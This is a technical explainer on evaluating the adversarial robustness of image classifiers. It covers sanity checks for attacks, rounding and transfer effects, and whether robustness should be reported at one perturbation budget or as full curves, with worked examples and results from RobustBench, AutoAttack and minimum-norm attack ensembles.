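The success rate of a fixed-budget attack should never fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If PGD breaks 60% of the images at 8/255 but only 55% at 16/255, it must have missed adversarial examples for at least 5% of the images at 16/255.

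An attack's success rate must reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, since the attacker could then replace the image with one of another class. In ℓ∞, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy at 0.5 cannot exceed 10%. Verma and Swami reported almost 40% at this budget for a CIFAR-10 defence and took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the defence after removing the unstable calculations, using a hinge loss on the logits and trying several targets and starting points. Their attack reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

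These checks are less useful for minimum-norm attacks. A robustness curve computed from one set of distances always passes the first check, because the number of distances below ε cannot fall as ε grows. An attack that starts from a mislabelled image always passes the second, however far from the original it stops. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise reporting the distances themselves for unlimited attacks. For example, a median ℓ2 distance above 9 on MNIST must be wrong, because the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9. This limit catches only gross failures, since the best attacks had median distances below 3 even on robust MNIST networks.

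Other warning signs come from comparing attacks:

- A single gradient step breaks more images than many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
- Doubling the number of steps still increases the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

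Pintor and colleagues automated several such checks. For instance, their program compares the loss at an image with the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, and reports a problem if the loss varies by 10% or more on average. It also flags attacks that were still making noticeable progress in their last ten steps.

The program also tests whether an attack succeeds with an unlimited budget. Auto-PGD failed this test on two to five of the ten images tried for each of five RobustBench networks. These failures don't justify Pintor and colleagues' conclusion that the evaluations of these networks are unreliable, because without a limit the attack can get stuck in regions it would never reach at 8/255. When Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks on ten CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy was less than one percentage point below AutoAttack's figure.

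An evaluation can also pass every check and still be wrong. Carlini and colleagues say their list of checks is neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy it.

### Rounding and noise at the boundary

A perfect minimum-norm attack returns an image exactly on the boundary, where even the rounding from saving it to a file can restore the correct label. In the linear example, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation lowers both pixels to 0.2143, which is 54.64 on the scale from 0 to 255. An image file rounds this to 55, or 0.2157. The margin is then 7 × 0.2157 − 1.5 = 0.01, so the classifier is correct. Lowering the first pixel by one more step, to 54, makes the margin −0.002, and the image is misclassified again.

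Carlini and Wagner run a greedy search after rounding to make repairs of this kind, and it never failed in their experiments. They note that rounding rarely matters for FGSM with a budget of 0.1, because its changes are much larger than the gap between storable values. PGD with a budget of 0.3 takes the two-pixel image to (0.2, 0.2). Each pixel is then exactly 51 on the file scale, so rounding leaves the image unchanged and the margin stays at −0.1.

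Noise has a similar effect. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 changes each pixel of the two-pixel image, the margin varies with a standard deviation of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. An image on the boundary regains its correct label about half the time. The fixed-budget attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reached a margin of −0.5, two standard deviations past the boundary, so its image regains the correct label only about 2% of the time. This is why FAB was unsuitable for randomised defences. An attack that averages over the randomness can be much more reliable. Athalye and colleagues' attack on random resizing and padding succeeded on every image, even though they counted a success only if the network gave the chosen wrong label in all ten runs.

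Going too far past the boundary can also make an attack easier to detect. Roth and colleagues built a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how much the logits change. It detects Carlini-Wagner examples because noise often changes their labels, and PGD examples because the network is abnormally confident about them. Tramèr and colleagues evaded both checks by using PGD to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. Roth and colleagues had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255, but their detector caught only 17% of the examples made this way, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

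### Transfer to other models

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model other than the one the attacker used to make it. Boundary examples transfer poorly because two models rarely have exactly the same boundary. Take a second classifier for the two-pixel image, with

> margin(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5.

The smallest ℓ2 perturbation for the original classifier moves the input to (0.26, 0.18), where the second classifier has a margin of 0.08 and is still right. Setting Carlini and Wagner's confidence parameter κ to 0.5 makes their attack continue until the original classifier's margin is −0.5. The attack then ends at (0.2, 0.1), where the second classifier's margin is −0.4, so the example transfers. This perturbation has length 0.5 instead of 0.4.

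Experiments with real networks show the same trade-off. *TREND* (2020) reports that PGD examples transferred more readily than those from DeepFool or from the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0. Raising κ improved transfer but required larger perturbations. Carlini and colleagues recommend high-confidence examples for transfer tests. Even good transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

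A test with DeepFool made a defence by Das and colleagues look much more robust than it was. The defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Because the compression has no usable gradient, Das and colleagues ran DeepFool on the network without it, then tried the resulting images on the full defence. When Pintor and colleagues repeated this test, accuracy remained at 74%. They reduced it to 1% by using PGD to maximise the confidence of the misclassification and BPDA to approximate the missing gradient. High confidence alone would probably not have been enough, since Auto-PGD examples made without the compression still left accuracy at 51% with cross-entropy loss and 70% with DLR loss.

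## Should robustness be reported at one budget or over all budgets?

Even a perfect attack would return a separate minimal distance for every test image, so testers would still have to choose how to summarize those distances when comparing models. Papers usually report robust accuracy at one budget, the mean distance or the median distance, and some plot the whole robustness curve.

### Four summaries of the same distances

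Suppose an attack finds the exact minimal distances of five images for two models. For model A they are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.12. For model B all five are 0.05.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | More robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust accuracy at 0.04 | 40% | 100% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 0.06 | 40% | 0% | A |
| Median distance | 0.04 | 0.05 | B |
| Mean distance | 0.062 | 0.05 | A |

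Robust accuracy is the height of the robustness curve at one budget, the median is the budget at which the curve drops below 50%, and the mean is the area under the curve. The two full curves show that B is more robust at budgets from 0.02 to just under 0.05, and A is more robust from 0.05 to just under 0.12.

The mean is sensitive to a few large distances. If A's last distance were 0.5 instead of 0.12, its mean would rise to 0.138 and its median would stay at 0.04. The same would happen if the attack did badly on that image. This is why Mura and colleagues tune their attack to minimise the median. But the median does not depend on how large the distances are for the more robust half of the images. Cinà and colleagues point out that neither the median nor the success rate at one budget shows whether an attack still fails at larger budgets, and such failures could be a sign of a programming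 error.

### The case for one budget

A single budget suits a tester who has a particular attacker in mind. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.04, model A's distances of 0.10 and 0.12 are no better than distances of 0.05, and B is the safer model.

A fixed budget also makes a public ranking simple. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every network at the same budget, so results from different groups are comparable. Croce and colleagues also invite researchers to submit results from attacks designed for a particular defence, especially when AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. RobustBench ranks models for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and common corruptions such as blur, because these are the most studied settings. In May 2026 its documentation still used AutoAttack at 8/255 in its example for CIFAR-10.

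Many defences are also built for the budget at which they are tested. The 12 networks that Mura and colleagues attacked were adversarially trained at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 or 4/255 for ImageNet, the same budgets used in the tests. A test at 16/255 would measure robustness to larger perturbations than these networks were designed to resist.

Computing time is a weaker argument. On a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, one run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy took 3.6 seconds and gave robust accuracy at one budget, while the tuned version of FMN took 4.8 seconds and gave it at every budget. Mura and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD five times in a binary search over the budget, which took 18.2 seconds and gave a median distance of 0.054, compared with 0.053 for FMN. These times exclude the tuning, which took over four minutes.

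### Where do the customary budgets come from?

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, reviewed 22 robustness papers from three machine-learning conferences. Twelve reported results at a single budget, five at a few budgets, and five over a wide range. Risse et al. found no stated reasons for the customary budgets. RobustBench does give a reason, that no permitted perturbation should change an image's true label.

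The distance between images of different classes sets a rough limit on any budget. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest such ℓ∞ distance in several datasets and found 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. A classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once the budget reaches half this distance, because the image halfway between the two originals can have only one label, so at least one of the originals must be vulnerable. Risse and colleagues put the threshold at the full distance. Half the distance is 0.035, or about 9/255, for the traffic signs, so a budget of 8/255 would be close to the limit. For CIFAR-10, it is more than four times 8/255.

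A perturbation can change what an image shows even when it is much smaller than the distance to any other image in the dataset. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether this happens at a budget of 8/255. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 73.71% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong.

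Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of these four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. This rule made 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. Most of the raters made the same mistake as the network on 39% of the invalid images, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. The other invalid images showed nothing clear. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%.

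They also estimated that people would classify 90.46% of all the attacked images correctly, assuming people would be right about every image the network got right. Their projections of robust accuracy for larger networks and more training data levelled off at about the same value, so they consider a perfect score at 8/255 impossible.

The study is small, and all three human raters belonged to the research team. Some of their errors had nothing to do with the attack. Their accuracy on the attacked images works out to about 64%, 25% lower than on the clean versions, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean images. Which images are invalid also depends on the network, since AutoAttack changes each image differently for each network. A leaderboard that left out invalid images would need new human labels for every entry or would have to apply one network's list to all the others.

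Even with these reservations, the result undermines the assumption that 8/255 is too small to change a label. It supports using a smaller budget, but not necessarily reporting a full curve, because a curve that continues past 8/255 includes budgets at which even more images may be invalid.

A smaller budget can also be more dangerous if the defender tries to detect attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports how often simple detectors flagged AutoAttack's images. The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 network and a logistic-regression detector with access to the network. The last column is the share of images that both fooled the network and escaped detection.

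| ℓ∞ budget | Attack success | Attacks the detector missed | Undetected successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 30.3% | 17.1% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 40.7% | 9.4% |

An attacker would do best against this detector at a budget of 1/255. However, AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and attacks designed for that purpose have defeated several detectors at larger budgets.

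### When curves cross

If one model's robustness curve were above the other's at every budget, the two models would rank in the same order whichever budget was used. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer proposed reporting the whole curve in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019). Risse and colleagues then showed how much the ranking could depend on the budget. They used PGD to estimate ℓ∞ curves for CIFAR-10 networks trained with four kinds of robust training. These included maximum margin regularisation (MMR), which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

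| Training | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wong and Kolter's provable training | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network was the most robust of the four at 1/255 and the least robust at 8/255. Both budgets are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 use. The networks were small, with only two convolutional layers, and at least one, MMR with adversarial training, was trained for a budget of 2/255, well below 8/255. Part of the reversal may therefore come from testing networks outside the range they were trained for.

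No finite list of budgets can rule out such reversals. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists with no budget in common, there are two classifiers and a dataset for which the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other. Their proof puts the data on a line, with one classifier's boundary to the left of the other's and no data in between. Each classifier is then vulnerable mainly at the points on its own side, so the distances from its boundary to those points can be chosen independently of the other classifier's.

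For example, suppose there are seven images, of which two lie 1.5 to the left of the first boundary and two lie 3.5 to the left of it. One lies 0.5 to the right of the second boundary, and two lie 2.5 to the right of it. The boundaries are far enough apart that no perturbation of size 4 can move an image to the boundary farther from it. Both classifiers label all seven images correctly without an attack.

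| Budget | Images broken, first classifier | Images broken, second classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

A tester who used only budgets 1 and 3 would prefer the first classifier, and one who used only 2 and 4 would prefer the second. Real curves are unlikely to alternate like this, but even a single crossing makes the ranking depend on the budget. Two attacks' curves for the same model can also cross, as those of LogBarrier and BIM did on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

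A curve can also show that a network has been fitted to the tested budget. Risse and colleagues found that the ℓ∞ curves of two networks trained for a budget of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on a similar dataset of clothing images, changed slope near that value. They suggest that training may have moved the boundary only just past 0.1 for many images, which would improve robust accuracy at 0.1 but not much at slightly larger budgets. Model B above is an extreme case, since it withstands every perturbation smaller than 0.05 and none of size 0.05.

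Which of two classifiers is more robust can also depend on the norm. If the limits on pixel values are ignored, the curves of a two-class linear classifier in different norms differ only in scale. In the two-pixel example, every ℓ∞ distance is 5/7 of the ℓ2 distance. The scale factor differs between classifiers, so two curves may cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. Risse and colleagues found that one of two CIFAR-10 networks was more robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, while the other was more robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

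### Minimum-norm ensembles

By 2026, minimum-norm attacks were fast enough to compare full robustness curves on a large scale. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models on 1,000 images each, under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They used 17 of the models to choose ensembles of attacks and tested the ensembles on the other 13.

The ensembles choose from seven minimum-norm attacks, including APGD_min, the version of Auto-PGD with a moving budget. Each attack can run untargeted, against each of the nine most likely wrong classes, or from up to five random starting points. Scionis and colleagues recorded the smallest distance in each run after every 10 queries, up to 1,000. They could then calculate how any division of queries would have performed without rerunning the attacks.

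A greedy algorithm divides the queries among the attacks. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly extends the run that would raise the average attack optimality most per additional query. If 400 more queries for one run would raise the score by 2 points and 1,000 more for another would raise it by 3, the algorithm extends the first. It stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Since it never takes queries away from a run, a tester can start with the smallest ensemble and extend the same runs later.

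With 12,000 queries in ℓ2, PDGD receives 6,100, ALMA 3,000, and APGD_min the rest. In ℓ0, σ-zero receives 8,500. More than half the queries in every norm go to random restarts and targeted runs, so by the algorithm's measure, repeating good attacks in different ways was more useful than adding weaker ones.

### AutoAttack at the standard budgets

The most direct test compares robust accuracy at the budgets AutoAttack normally uses. The table shows the number of held-out models on which the ensembles gave robust accuracy equal to or lower than AutoAttack's. The last column gives the range of AutoAttack's average queries per image.

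| Norm | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | AutoAttack's queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 219–3,682 |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 372–7,006 |
| ℓ∞ | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 192–6,691 |

With 12,000 queries, average robust accuracy in ℓ1 was 0.6 percentage points lower under the ensembles than under AutoAttack, compared with 1.5 points lower in ℓ2. Four of the five ℓ∞ results counted in the ensembles' favour were ties.

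The ensembles often used much more computation than AutoAttack, which stops working on an image once it finds a successful attack. In ℓ1, AutoAttack never averaged more than 3,682 queries on a held-out model, but ensembles with 4,000 queries equalled or beat it on only two models. Their better result took 12,000 queries, more than three times as many as AutoAttack averaged on any of these models. The comparison is also a little unfair to the ensembles, because they use all their queries on every image, and a tester interested in one budget could stop them early.

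More computation does not fully explain the ensembles' advantage in ℓ2. On seven of the eight held-out CIFAR-10 models, they gave a robust accuracy 0.1 to 0.8 points lower than AutoAttack did, using 4,000 queries while AutoAttack averaged between 5,872 and 7,006. Their largest gains, up to 4.8 points, were on ImageNet, but there they used 12,000 queries and AutoAttack used at most 3,231.

Of the 13 held-out models, twelve were trained for ℓ∞, one for ℓ0, and none specifically for ℓ2. Four of the models used to build the ensembles were trained for ℓ2, and on those the ensembles had no advantage over AutoAttack. With 12,000 queries, they matched it on three models and broke one fewer image on the fourth. The improvement in ℓ2 is therefore useful for testing a model against perturbations it was not trained to resist, but much less useful for a leaderboard of models trained for ℓ2.

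The held-out models are also less independent than the split suggests. Nine of the 13 come from a paper or group that also supplied a model for building the ensembles. For example, three of the ImageNet models come from one paper by Singh and colleagues, with one used for building and two for testing.

### Comparing whole curves

The ensembles look stronger when measured by attack optimality. With 12,000 queries, they matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. This comparison favours the ensembles in two ways.

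The ensembles and the score's reference distances come from the same pool of attacks, which does not include AutoAttack. If AutoAttack found a closer adversarial example than any attack in the pool, the reference would not change. A score of 99.6% therefore means that an ensemble does nearly as well as all the attacks in its pool combined. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget avoids this problem because it needs no reference. By that measure, AutoAttack was stronger on eight of the 13 models in ℓ∞.

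AutoAttack also doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below one of these lines, the line overstates robust accuracy and makes AutoAttack look weaker. For example, if robust accuracy fell from 60% to 35% to 20% at equally spaced budgets, a line between the first and last values would give 40% at the middle budget instead of 35%. Where the curve rises above the line, the error makes AutoAttack look stronger. On most ℓ∞ models the two scores differ by less than half a point, so these errors could affect the count. In ℓ2 on ImageNet the scores differ by about 2.7 to 4.7 points, which is harder to explain by interpolation.

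The pool contains only attacks that use gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use them. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles cannot properly test defences that mask gradients, and they suggest adding gradient-free attacks to the pool.

The ensembles can still save time when a new defence is clearly worse than an existing one. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so if the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, there is little point in continuing. Scionis and colleagues say this proves that the new model is less robust at every budget, but the old model's curve is also only an upper bound, which a stronger attack might lower. A reversal is unlikely with a gap as wide as in their example, where robust accuracy at 8/255 is 36.0% for one model and 66.7% for the other.

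### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

Scionis and colleagues propose replacing the ranking at one budget with a defence optimality index. They first construct an imaginary best defence by taking, for each image, the largest distance that any model achieved. A model's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the best defence's curve.

In the five-image example, suppose both models' distances are listed in the same image order. The best defence then has distances of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12, with a mean of 0.074. Model A's index is 0.062/0.074, or 84%, and model B's is 0.05/0.074, or 68%.

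The area under a curve is the mean distance, and every model's area is divided by the same number. The index therefore ranks models in the same order as their mean distances, provided the attacks eventually break every image. Adding a very robust model to the pool would lower the other models' indices without changing their order. Like the mean, the index is sensitive to a few large distances.

Scionis and colleagues support the change with evidence that rankings depend on the budget. They ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the ℓ2 budget varied. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places as the ℓ∞ budget varied. Some of these moves may reflect tiny differences in accuracy. At the standard ℓ2 budget, five CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a model could move four places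 within this group if its accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

How much a leaderboard changes when models are ranked by index instead of at one budget depends on which models are in it. The ℓ2 ranking includes models trained for various norms, and two of these make some of the largest moves from their places at 0.5. One trained for ℓ1 rises from 14th to third, and one trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together rises from 16th to seventh. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, no model moves more than two places from its rank at 8/255. The main change is at the top, where a network by Gowal and colleagues rises from third to first. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models, both for ImageNet, whose order in ℓ∞ reverses beyond the standard budget.

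A model's index in one norm still does not describe its robustness in general. The network by Gowal and colleagues ranks first of 20 in ℓ∞ but in the bottom half in the other three norms. The model trained for ℓ1 ranks in the top three in those three norms but 16th in ℓ∞.

The index gives equal weight to all budgets, so the tester doesn't have to choose one, but this includes budgets at which a perturbation may have changed the true label. A tester could instead measure the area only up to the largest acceptable budget. In the five-image example, stopping at 0.05 reduces model A's average to 0.038 and leaves model B's at 0.05, so B is ahead again. The result then depends on where the tester stops. Risse and colleagues recommend full curves but accept that testers must still judge which perturbations count as small, especially when curves cross.
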